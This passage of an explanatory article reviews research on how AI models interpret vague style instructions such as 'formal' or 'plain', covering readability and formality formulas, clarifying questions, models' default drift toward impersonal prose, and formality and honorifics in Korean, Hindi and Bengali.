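# How AI models interpret vague style instructions, and whose norms they follow

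## What does a word such as "formal" or "plain" leave open?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to produce new text. People use these assistants to draft and revise letters, reports and messages, and they often include a style instruction, such as a request for "formal", "plain" or "natural" writing. They rarely define the word, so the model has to apply a standard of its own, and two people who use the same word may not be equally satisfied with the result.

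Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, print an example. They gave GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, a passage whose narrator sits strapped to a wooden chair and pulls at the straps. The model rewrote it to twelve different instructions. Four of the results show the range, here in the words for what movement the narrator has left:

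| Instruction to the model | The narrator's remaining movement |
|---|---|
| make it read "more naturally in English" | "I could still twist my torso a little" |
| use "clear and straightforward language" | "I could still turn my body side to side" |
| write "in a more formal way" | "I retained limited ability to rotate my torso laterally" |
| use "a more polished academic style" | "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained" |

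The instruction to read naturally produced contractions and everyday phrases. The request for clear and straightforward language, which the researchers filed under "plain language", turned the torso into a body, and the leather and the chair dropped out of the sentences as well. "More formal" put Latin-derived verbs in place of common ones: this narrator "attempted" and "retained" where the plain one tried and could. The academic version went furthest. The word "I" disappeared, the struggle became "attempted movement", and a scene of captivity now reads like a physiotherapist's notes. (Sourati and colleagues printed their own paraphrase of the source passage, so the safer comparison is between one rewrite and another.)

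Nobody told GPT-3.5 that academic prose avoids "I" or that plain prose can leave out the mention of leather. The instruction for the formal version prohibited adding or removing content, and the one for the academic version prohibited changing the meaning, but everything else was left to the model.

### Why these words are vague

Linguists call adjectives like "tall", "strong" and "formal" gradable, because a thing can have more or less of the quality they describe. *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adopts a common account in which "strong" means having a strength above some threshold θ, and the meaning of the word does not fix θ. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) says that speaker and listener are both usually unsure where the threshold lies. A formal letter is still formal after the writer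 adds one contraction. If the writer keeps adding them, the letter eventually stops being formal, but nobody can say which contraction made the difference.

The threshold also depends on the comparison class, the set of things that something is judged against. Lipkin and colleagues use the example of Mia, who is tall. A listener pictures a very different range of heights if she plays professional basketball than if she is three years old. Similarly, a greeting and a full stop are enough to make a text message formal, but a contract written in that style would seem informal.

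Their experiment suggests how much information a listener needs to interpret such a word. Sixty people, in two groups, read sentences about a fictional tug-of-war player called Jack, such as that he was "very strong" or very strong for a beginner, and moved a slider to the threshold they thought each sentence implied. An OpenAI model of the time estimated the same thresholds. For sentences without a negation, the spread of its estimates was close to the spread of people's answers. It did worse on "not strong" and "weak", though that model is now several generations old. The description of the game gave the model a scale and an average strength of 50, and in the second round it gave separate averages of 30, 50 and 70 for beginners, intermediate players and professionals. Someone who types "make this formal" doesn't give the model a scale or a group to compare against.

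People also apply such words by their own standards. Égré and colleagues cite evidence that people call others "tall" or "heavy" partly by comparison with their own height and weight. That evidence is not about prose, but a solicitor and a student could easily set different thresholds for "formal" for much the same reason.

Vague words can still be useful. Égré and colleagues observe that "I can run the steeplechase very fast" is more useful than a figure in minutes and seconds to a listener who has no idea of racing times, because it places the runner relative to other runners. Similarly, a person who wants a letter to sound right can often say "formal" but could not list the features that would make it so.

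Strength in the tug-of-war game is a single quantity, whereas formality combines several. Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*, distinguish surface formality, which is attention to form for the sake of convention, from deep formality, which is attention to form so that nobody can mistake the meaning. In their example of deep formality, "I'll see him tomorrow" becomes "Karen Jones will see John Smith on October 13, 1999". The longer sentence is harder for a stranger to misread, though it is no politer and its words are no grander. Heylighen and Dewaele expect the two kinds to go together most of the time, but they don't in the chair passage, where the formal rewrite has a loftier vocabulary but still uses an "I" that readers can't identify unless they know who is speaking. "Plain" is ambiguous in the same way, since short words, short sentences and fewer details are different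 changes, and a user might want only one of them.

### Unstated preferences and real indifference

An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that affects whether the user gets what they wanted. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary language should not fully replace programming languages. They use "underspecification" more broadly, for any loosening of what a request requires, and distinguish two kinds. In pragmatic underspecification, the speaker has preferences, perhaps unconscious ones, and relies on the listener to infer them. In indifferent underspecification, the speaker would accept any of several outcomes equally.

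Suppose a tenant asks for a formal letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The tenant may think it too obvious to mention that the letter should have no contractions, which Wagner and colleagues call a clear intention. The tenant may also have a latent preference, such as a dislike of "I hereby demand" that they discover only on reading the draft and so could not have mentioned in the request. If the tenant leaves the order of the complaints to the model's judgement, they are delegating, though some orders would still be bad. These are all cases of pragmatic underspecification, where a wrong guess is a failure. The tenant may be truly indifferent to other details, such as whether the date goes on the left or right of the page, and the model cannot get those wrong.

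Wagner and colleagues put the distinction in terms of sets. Let M be the set of all possible texts, C_exp the constraints that the user stated, and C_imp the constraints that the user expects but left unsaid. Each constraint c is a test that a text y either passes, c(y) = 1, or fails, c(y) = 0. The acceptable texts are the ones that pass every test:

{ y in M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp ∪ C_imp }

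The request shows only the explicit constraints, C_exp. Two users who type identical words can have quite different implicit constraints, C_imp, so a letter that pleases one can fail the other. In the information-theoretic framework of Wagner and colleagues, the finished text cannot carry more information about what the user had in mind than the user's own words carried. A better model can therefore make better guesses about what people usually want, but it has no basis for guessing how a particular user differs from the usual unless the user says so.

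### Two ways to put a number on style

Researchers who want to know whether a text became plainer or more formal need a measure, and two old formulas turn up again and again. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, for instance, use both to score rewrites by language models. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the American school grade at which a reader could cope with a text:

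Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed the formula in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975) by testing 531 enlisted members of the US Navy. The sailors took a standard reading test and then filled in the gaps in passages from training manuals, where every fifth word had been deleted. Each passage was assigned the grade level at which half of the readers of that level restored at least 35 percent of the missing words, and the researchers used regression to relate those levels to sentence and word length. The paper describes the result as "specifically for Navy use", but people have since applied it to many other kinds of text.

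For the chair passage, the formula puts the two sentences printed for "plain language" at about grade 2.5 and the two for "academic" at about grade 12, though both pairs describe the same strapped-in narrator.

The Heylighen-Dewaele score is a measure of formality. The formula appears with a table of Dutch examples in Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, and their 1999 report sets out the reasoning. Each word class enters as a percentage of all the words in the text:

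Heylighen-Dewaele score = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

The score is meant to estimate how little a text depends on its context. Pronouns and adverbs lower it because words like "he" and "there" point to something outside the sentence. Verbs lower it because their tense ties them to a particular time. Nouns raise it because they mostly keep their meaning from one situation to the next, and articles, adjectives and prepositions raise it because they tend to accompany nouns. Conjunctions don't count either way. When "They destroyed a building" becomes "The destruction of a building", the pronoun and the verb disappear and the score rises. GPT-3.5 made the same kind of change when it wrote "torsional mobility" to say that a narrator could still twist.

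Two invented sentences show how the arithmetic works and where it goes astray:

| | "The thing with the guy at the pub was a mess." | "We sincerely regret that we must now decline." |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 11 | 8 |
| Syllables | 11 | 12 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 1.0 − 15.59 = 0.5 | 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 5.2 |
| Words that raise formality | 4 nouns, 4 articles, 2 prepositions (90.9%) | none (0%) |
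| Words that lower formality | 1 verb (9.1%) | 3 verbs, 2 pronouns, 2 adverbs (87.5%) |
| Heylighen-Dewaele score | (90.9 − 9.1 + 100) ÷ 2 = 90.9 | (0 − 87.5 + 100) ÷ 2 = 6.3 |

The pub sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade low enough for a child who has barely started school. Its words are easy, but a reader who was not at the pub learns almost nothing from it, and the formula doesn't measure that kind of difficulty. It doesn't measure word order either, so shuffling the eleven words into nonsense would leave both scores unchanged.

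The formality scores seem reversed. "Thing" and "guy" count as formal because they are nouns, though Heylighen and Dewaele themselves say that "thing" should probably count as informal. The low score for the letter sentence is partly right by their own definition, because who "we" are, what they decline and when "now" is all depend on context. The sentence sounds formal but is partly informal by that definition. A person who asks an assistant for a formal refusal would still very likely be content with it.

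In one respect, the two sentences are not a fair test of the measure. Heylighen and Dewaele think a sample needs a few hundred words before the score is even minimally reliable, and they would score a single sentence only as an illustration. Real texts fall in a much narrower band. Chang and colleagues scored 8,303 of them, including news articles, novels, Reddit posts and episode recaps. The middle 95 percent ran from about 40 to 69 on formality and from grade 2.8 to 12.9 on reading difficulty. They also had a small language model judge which of two versions of a text was more formal and which was harder to read. It agreed with each formula about 73 percent of the time, which is well above chance, but that figure doesn't show whether the formula or the model was wrong when they disagreed. The formulas are appealing because anyone can recompute them, though Chang and colleagues do not call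 them authoritative. A rise in either score is best read as a change in word and sentence length, or in word classes, which may not be the change a user had in mind.

### Register, norm and variety

In the Dutch data, conversation scores around 40 on the Heylighen-Dewaele formality scale, novels 52, scientific texts 66 and newspapers 68. These are differences of register, the kind of language that goes with a situation, such as a legal letter or a chat between friends. Much of what a user leaves unsaid in "make it formal" is the register. For example, a tenant who asks for this when writing to a landlord wants the formality usual in such letters.

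A phrase is right or wrong in a register according to a norm, a shared standard of what counts as correct or fitting language in a group or setting. These norms are often specific to one language. For example, leaving the particle "ne" out of a French negative marks speech as casual, but English has no such particle. Partly for that reason, Heylighen and Dewaele based their score on word classes, but they warn that it can still compare texts only within a single language.

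A language variety is a form of a language used by a region or group, such as British English or African American English. Speakers of any variety have careful and casual ways of using it, so a sentence can fit the register and still belong to the wrong variety. "She had gotten the letter" is normal in formal American prose but looks like a mistake to many British readers. If a British user asks for natural English and the model writes "gotten", it has followed an American norm instead of the user's.

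### Where a model's standard could come from

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, so patterns that are common there become likely in its output. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate and tasks that a program can score. They also pay raters to compare or score its answers, and the record of which answer in each pair the rater preferred is called preference data. Developers commonly use this data to train a separate reward model, which scores new answers automatically, and those scores guide further training. Sometimes another AI model compares the answers instead of people. The finished assistant has a default style, which it uses when nothing in the request settles how to write, and some working notion of what "formal" or "plain" calls for.

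A model's notion of formal writing could come from its training text, if the model reproduces whatever that text most often presents as formal. It could also come from the raters, whose tastes decide which answers count as good. Sourati and colleagues point to both sources, and describe the raters as "a limited set of annotators". A third possible source is the reward models, which learn from a finite sample of the raters' choices and then score many answers that no rater saw.

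## Does the model ask what was meant, or guess?

When a word in a request is vague, a model can guess what the user meant or involve the user in deciding. Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks for a formal letter to the landlord. The assistant could write one letter without comment. It could first ask whether the tenant wants a polite reminder or the first step in a legal dispute. It could write the letter and mention that it assumed the tenant and landlord were still on good terms. Or it could write a mild version and a stern one and let the tenant choose.

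Models mostly seem to produce one version without comment, though the evidence is fairly thin. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) starts from the observation that models often commit to one reading of a request without mentioning the others. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the same habit among the weaknesses of language models but gives no figures.

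Saparina and Lapata measured a related problem. They gave models ambiguous database requests such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and told the models to look for ambiguity and answer every reading. The best of the four off-the-shelf models found all the readings in only 18.3% of the ambiguous requests. With questions about a passage of text, the same model also saw ambiguity where there was none: when a question had only one meaning, fewer than half of the answers it listed were right. Neither group of researchers counted how often an assistant asks a user what "formal" means.

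### How often the guess is right

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when a request leaves something out. They chose three jobs that businesses give to language models: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. For each job they collected 20 requirements that at least one of three annotators considered important. Some covered content, such as warning travellers about the weather, and others covered style or format, such as making the text easy to skim. Each prompt in the main experiment stated only ten of the 20. A script or another language model checked the outputs against all 20. On a sample, the language model's verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time.

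When a prompt left out a requirement, compliance fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. Models did this most often for format requirements (70.7% of cases), such as opening with a summary, and least often for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances (22.9%), such as a weather warning.

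A model can "guess" a requirement, in Yang and colleagues' sense, without working out anything about the person who wrote the prompt. A model that opens every answer with a summary will guess correctly only for people who want one. The 41.1% is better read as the share of cases in which the model's default happened to match what the annotators thought important. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because those requirements are widely shared, so post-training has built them in.

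Defaults also change when a model is updated. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who had relied on that trait without asking for it would have got it less often from the same prompt.

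Stating every requirement also caused failures. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many of the failures did not involve a conflict. For example, compliance with "use analogies and examples" fell by 81.3% on GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues got better results with a program that chose which requirements to state and dropped many that the model met by default. On Llama 3.3, it raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. For someone who wants a formal letter, this suggests naming the one or two things the model usually gets wrong in formal letters, rather than defining formality in full.

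Newer models have replaced all the models tested, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. The more capable models in the study met more of the unstated requirements, so current ones may well do better than 41.1%, and they probably handle long lists better. The trouble with updates seems less likely to disappear, because a more capable model can still have a different default from the one it replaces.

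### Training a model to list the readings

Saparina and Lapata trained a model to list the possible readings of a request and give an answer for each, so that it would neither guess silently nor hold up the user with a question. They started with a small version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

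The scoring needs only a set of acceptable answers to each question. A matching procedure pairs each of the model's answers with at most one acceptable answer, so repeating an answer earns nothing extra. Each pair gets a match score between 0 and 1. For a database request, the score is 1 if both queries return the same results and 0 otherwise. For a question about a passage, it depends on how many words the two answers share. The total then counts in one of two ways:

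Recall reward, for ambiguous questions = sum of match scores ÷ number of acceptable answers

Precision reward, for clear questions = sum of match scores ÷ number of answers the model gave

One passage describes the states that ruled Silesia, a region of Central Europe. After a question about Bohemia, the next question is "What other state ruled it?" Greater Moravia, the early Polish state and the Holy Roman Empire are all acceptable answers, depending on the period. A model that lists two of them earns a recall reward of 2/3, and it still earns 2/3 if it adds a wrong answer, because recall doesn't penalize extra answers. On a clear question, a model that gives the right answer and a wrong one earns a precision reward of only 1/2. These rewards are meant to make the model list alternatives where they exist and give one answer where they don't.

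| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions about a passage: all acceptable answers found | 45.5% | 61.0% |
| Ambiguous database requests: all readings found | 3.8% | 74.1% |
| Clear questions about a passage: share of listed answers that were right | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Clear database requests: share of listed answers that were right | 18.8% | 74.7% |

The gains on database requests are large, and the trained model also found every reading for 49.1% of the requests in a separate collection it had not trained on. On questions with passages, it found more of the acceptable answers but still listed needless alternatives for clear questions. The training mix may partly explain this, since it had three ambiguous questions for every clear one, and training did not penalize extra answers to the ambiguous ones. People who checked a sample of the listed readings judged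 that about nine in ten matched the answers given with them.

Saparina and Lapata also report that sampling several separate answers from a model did not cover the range of possible interpretations. If the same holds for style, a user who presses "regenerate" to get a different interpretation of "formal" may get new wording based on the same interpretation.

Saparina and Lapata's method would need changes before it could handle style words. It allows for at most five readings, and they suggest that a question may work better when there are more. Formality comes in degrees and combines several traits, so its readings can't all be listed, as the film request's two can. A model could still offer two or three versions that differ enough to be useful. This would also catch latent preferences that a question would miss. The tenant, for example, could pick the version without "I hereby demand".

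### What developers want their assistants to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually the assistant should attempt the task and tell the user what further information would help. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, for example, it should answer for Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. But when a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about tone and shared memories, because a generic card would be of little use.

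When the assistant has to guess, OpenAI wants it to assume that users have preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being". This assumption is sensible for Rochester, since most people who ask probably mean the bigger city. It helps less with "formal", because the solicitor and the student have different thresholds for formality, and an average of the two might suit neither.

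OpenAI also prescribes a default tone, "professional". That word is as vague as "formal", so the company adds that the assistant should be courteous, comprehensible and not overly casual, and should sound like a colleague rather than a close friend. In its examples, "Yo! What's up?" is the wrong reply to "Hello" but the right one to "yooooooooo", so the user's own way of writing counts as evidence of what they want.

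This guidance is in the October 2025 edition. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, and its summary of the revision mentions unspecified small edits but not clarifying questions or tone. The document describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and they may not always behave that way.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a comparable document from Anthropic, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models and states that it plays a crucial role in their training. Anthropic also distinguishes the parties that Claude has to help: the company itself, the businesses that build products on its models, and the people who use those products. These parties could want different styles. For example, a customer's request for a "casual" reply from a bank's assistant may conflict with the bank's house style.

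Some products let users set some of their style preferences in advance. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, people could choose a base style and tone in ChatGPT's settings and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. These controls save users from repeating a preference, but the same person may want a warm tone in chat and a cold one in a letter to their landlord. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, can show a plan before it answers, so the user can correct a wrong assumption while the model is still working.

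ChatGPT users who leave the settings alone get the current default, which OpenAI adjusts often. Between February and May 2026, the company announced that successive updates had made the Instant models more measured in tone, less prone to caveats and less likely to use teasers such as "You'll never believe…". The last announcement described the models as "more natural in everyday conversations" without defining "natural".

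### When a question is worth the trouble

OpenAI's advice to weigh the two costs amounts to a small calculation. Let p be the chance that the model guesses wrong, L the time the user loses if it does, and q the time it takes to read and answer a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking saves time when

p × L > q

The figures below are invented, but they show how much depends on the task:

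| | Two-line email | Job application |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong guess (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Time lost to a wrong guess (L) | 20 seconds | 900 seconds |
| Average loss from guessing (p × L) | 6 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Time to answer a question (q) | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Asking saves time if p is above | 75% | about 7% |

The assistant should write the email without asking. Most of the time there will be nothing to correct, and if the tone is wrong, the user can type "less stiff" and have another version in about 20 seconds. The assistant could also offer two versions, since reading two more lines takes a few seconds. For the application, a question such as "Is this for a law firm or a start-up?" is worth asking. It takes 60 seconds but saves 135 on average, even if the answer prevents only half of the wrong guesses. The assistant could also offer two versions of the opening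 paragraph, since two complete applications would be a lot to read.

The table assumes that the user notices a wrong guess. Yang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that underspecification matters less to people in a chat than to developers, because people in a chat can keep asking until an answer satisfies them. But an applicant who doesn't know how formal such letters usually are in that country or profession may be satisfied with a bad one. They send it, hear nothing, and lose an interview rather than fifteen minutes, without ever learning that the tone was the problem.

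The chance of a wrong guess also varies from person to person. For an applicant whose idea of "formal" is close to the model's, it might be 5%, which makes the average loss from guessing 45 seconds, and a question would waste their time. For someone who learned to write letters under different conventions, the chance might be 50% and the average loss 450 seconds. Unless the assistant can tell the two apart, for instance from their past conversations, it will ask too few questions of the people whose expectations differ most from its defaults.

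## What does a model do when asked to be formal, and does that hold across languages?

Researchers who need formal sentences from a model often spell out what they mean. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), a paper on rewriting sentences at different levels of formality, includes a prompt for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The prompt defines formal sentences as ones with a hedging phrase, a nominalization (an action or quality expressed as a noun, such as "our decision" for "we decided") or the passive voice. Another prompt counts contractions and direct address as casual, and slang, emojis and grammatical errors as informal.

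Most users just type "formal", and the model chooses features like these itself, as GPT-3.5 did when Sourati and colleagues had it rewrite the chair passage. Such changes also raise the Heylighen-Dewaele score. But models make many of the same changes when nobody mentions formality, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the word "formal".

### Formal changes that nobody asked for

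Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, ran two experiments on this. In the first, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the 55 generated little or none of their text with it. The rest relied on it heavily. Compared with the essays of people who wrote alone, theirs had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives.

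The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people without AI were with theirs. The share of essays that stayed neutral on the question was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This comparison is weakened because people chose how much to use the model, and those who relied on it may already have had less to say about their own lives.

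The second experiment avoids that problem because it starts from the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the students revised, the share of each word class typically changed by less than 5%. When the models made a general revision, pronouns fell by 40 to 60% and adjectives rose by 57 to 90%. GPT-5 mini, which changed the most, also used 27% more nouns.

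Requests for "minimal" edits had nearly the same effect, reducing pronouns by 31 to 56% and increasing adjectives by 40 to 87%. Abdulhai and colleagues treat this as evidence that even light editing makes prose impersonal. However, the prompt they print tells the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which does not ask for minimal changes. A separate prompt that asked only for grammar revisions changed the essays much less. On one measure of change in meaning, GPT-5 mini scored 0.051 with the grammar prompt and 0.240 with the "minimal" one, both without the expert's feedback. The experiment shows that a plain request to rewrite makes an essay more impersonal, but it is weaker evidence about careful copy-editing.

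Even a grammar edit could change a writer's meaning. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude 3.5 Haiku, revising for grammar, used more formal words but reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion, which the reason now contradicts. It also deleted "perhaps", which made the sentence less formal by the definition in *Casual as an Anchor*, where hedging is a mark of formality.

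van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, found a similar drift in newer models. He gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When he asked them to "improve" a story while preserving its meaning, contractions fell by 31% on average, first-person pronouns fell by 9% and the average word became 8.5% longer. Abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common, and connectives such as "because" became rarer. One narrator's "We'd been friends since year 9" became "We had been friends since Year 9". Asking the models simply to "rewrite" the story produced almost the same pattern, so the word "improve" was not the cause.

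The fall in pronouns is much smaller than in the student essays, perhaps partly because people need "I" to tell a story about themselves but not to write an essay about cars. Words for emotions also became 14% more common, which doesn't fit a simple move towards formality, so "polished" may describe these rewrites better. The models cut contractions most in transcribed speech, less in Reddit posts and hardly at all in written recollections that were already fairly formal, which suggests that they move different kinds of writing towards a similar level of formality.

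A request to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% overall. Contractions returned to roughly their original level, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only about 10 to 15%.

### How much is left for the word "formal" to do

Models seem to lean the same way when they write new text. The heavy users' essays about money and happiness, much of which GPT-4o mini generated, had fewer pronouns and more nouns. The kind of text requested matters too. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) studied how the task changes the preferences that models express. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they note that naming a task also fixes a register. They class news articles and school essays as formal, and Reddit posts and vlog scripts as informal. A user who asks for a Reddit post therefore hints at a casual style without using a style word.

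Models therefore make English text fairly formal by default when they rewrite it, so the word "formal" in a request accounts for only part of the result's formality. Suppose a draft contains 20 contractions, a bare request to rewrite it leaves 14, and a request to rewrite it formally leaves none. Someone who compares the formal version with the draft will conclude that the word "formal" removed all 20, but it accounts for only 14. (These figures are invented, except that the drop from 20 to 14 roughly matches van Nuenen's 31%.) Neither van Nuenen nor Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for formality, so their results show how far the models drift without that request but not how much it would add.

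The tenant with the broken boiler might therefore get a formal enough letter without giving any style instruction, and adding "formal" could lead the model to write "I hereby demand". Someone who pastes in a chatty draft gets the model's usual changes as well as the ones they requested, and may not want both.

Models' default style may also be becoming less formal. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) analyzed texts about health misinformation and found a hint that models from 2026 use more contractions than earlier ones. The evidence is a stray "t", left behind when software split words such as "don't", and the paper describes it as inconclusive.

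### Korean speech levels

An English speaker can say "the engine is hot" without deciding how formal to be, but a Korean speaker has to choose a verb ending that expresses their relationship to the listener. These endings traditionally fall into six speech levels. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Korean university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, tested whether 11 models could keep to the three most common levels when acting as an assistant in a car. The researchers told the models which level to use for each answer. The second column of the table gives the verb "do" in a statement at each level.

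| Speech level | "do" | Typical use | Answers that kept to the level (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hapsyo (formal polite) | hamnida | first meetings, safety alerts, formal reports | 66% |
| haeyo (informal polite) | haeyo | everyday conversation, many AI assistants | 55% |
| hae (casual) | hae | family and close friends | 87% |

The models were best at the casual level and often confused the two polite ones. The instruction named the exact level, so this problem is different from the vagueness of "formal" in English. The mistake matters to a carmaker that wants its assistant to sound consistent. A driver who hears hapsyo in one sentence and haeyo in the next will still find the assistant polite, but may wonder why its manner keeps changing.

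An answer failed if even one sentence was at the wrong level. A model that got each sentence right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would still fail about 41% of five-sentence answers. A model could therefore score 55% even if far fewer than half of its sentences had the wrong ending.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to haeyo in 86% of answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 kept to haeyo in only 20% but to hapsyo in 73%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to haeyo in 83% and to hapsyo in 49%. These figures suggest that Llama tends towards hapsyo, the more formal level, and Claude towards haeyo, although the accuracy figures don't show which endings they used by mistake. Kanana, a small model, kept to haeyo in only 7% of answers even though it was made by the Korean company Kakao.

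Models had trouble recognizing the levels as well as producing them. When Jeong and colleagues tested language models alone as judges, the eight candidates agreed with human verdicts on hapsyo only 56% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 97% when the researchers added a simple program that checks the ending of each sentence. People also found hapsyo harder to judge than hae. Agreement among human annotators was 0.65 for hapsyo and 0.95 for hae, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can also disagree about politeness in languages without such endings.

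Formal Korean isn't always polite. Editorials and research abstracts consistently use a plain ending, "-da", which does not express politeness to a listener. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written Korean text, had five models proofread, polish and paraphrase such texts. Its prompts include an instruction to keep the plain ending and never switch to the polite ones. The precaution makes sense, because a model that took "formal" to mean "polite" would make an editorial sound as if it were addressing a customer. The study doesn't report how often the models switched without this instruction.

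### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

Hindi and Bengali also mark respect in their grammar, but the forms discussed here show respect for the person being talked about. In Hindi, "she is a doctor" can be "ve chikitsak hain", which is respectful, or "vaha chikitsak hai", which lacks the honorific forms. In Bengali, "he says" or "she says" is "tini bolen" with respect and "shey bole" without. The English sentences don't indicate the level of respect, so a model writing in either language has to choose how much to show.

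In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared how six models and Wikipedia's editors use honorifics in Hindi and Bengali. They sampled about 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, mostly biographies, and found honorific forms in 77.9% of the Hindi articles and 86.6% of the Bengali ones. They then gave the models people's names and facts about them, such as age, gender and reputation, and asked for a paragraph about each person. The models wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali in one version of the task, and in the other they wrote in English and then translated their own text.

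| Share of texts with honorific forms | Hindi, written directly | Hindi, translated | Bengali, written directly | Bengali, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.1% | 85.3% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 79.8% | 37.9% | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemma | 72.9% | 49.9% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| Mistral | 17.9% | 28.8% | 75.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 92.9% | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Krutrim-2 | 70.6% | 35.1% | 97.3% | 53.3% |

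The models differ from each other at least as much as they differ from Wikipedia. In Bengali, Llama used honorifics for almost everyone and Gemma for about one person in four. The clearest pattern is that translation lowered the share of people given honorifics in ten of the twelve comparisons. A likely reason is that the English draft has no honorifics to translate, so the model has to infer the right level of respect from the content and often doesn't. Someone who drafts a formal letter in English and has a model translate it into Hindi could leave out honorifics for the people named in it without noticing.

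These models are now old, and several were small, so the percentages probably don't describe current models. The measurements are also imperfect because they rely on GPT-4o's labels. When native speakers checked 100 Wikipedia articles per language, those labels matched theirs about 93% of the time in Hindi but only 85% in Bengali. In Bengali, GPT-4o missed about 15% of the honorific uses, so the true shares may be somewhat higher than reported.

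It is also unclear whether a model should copy Wikipedia. In the Hindi articles, men received honorifics about 82% of the time and women about 68%. Malala Yousafzai, the education activist, got them in Bengali but not in Hindi. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked native speakers which forms they would use in an article for a general audience, they chose honorifics somewhat more often than Wikipedia does, for about 81% of people in Hindi and 91% in Bengali. But only two speakers per language took part, and they didn't always agree.

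A request for "formal" writing doesn't specify who should get honorifics. Formal Hindi articles usually omit them for infamous people, such as R. E. Dyer, the British officer associated with the massacre at Jallianwala Bagh. A model that added honorifics throughout to sound formal would show Dyer respect, which many Hindi readers would find offensive. In English, the model could avoid the question by using "he".

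### A partly shared idea of informality

Given the differences between these languages, a model may learn formality separately for each one. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked inside Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, for signs of a representation shared across them. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian words that have both a literal and a slang meaning. "Fire", for example, is literal in a sentence about a big fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". Because the same word appeared in both senses, the model couldn't recognize slang from the word alone.

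They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 131,072 features, they computed how much more often it was active for slang:

Δ = share of slang uses where the feature is active − share of literal uses where it is active

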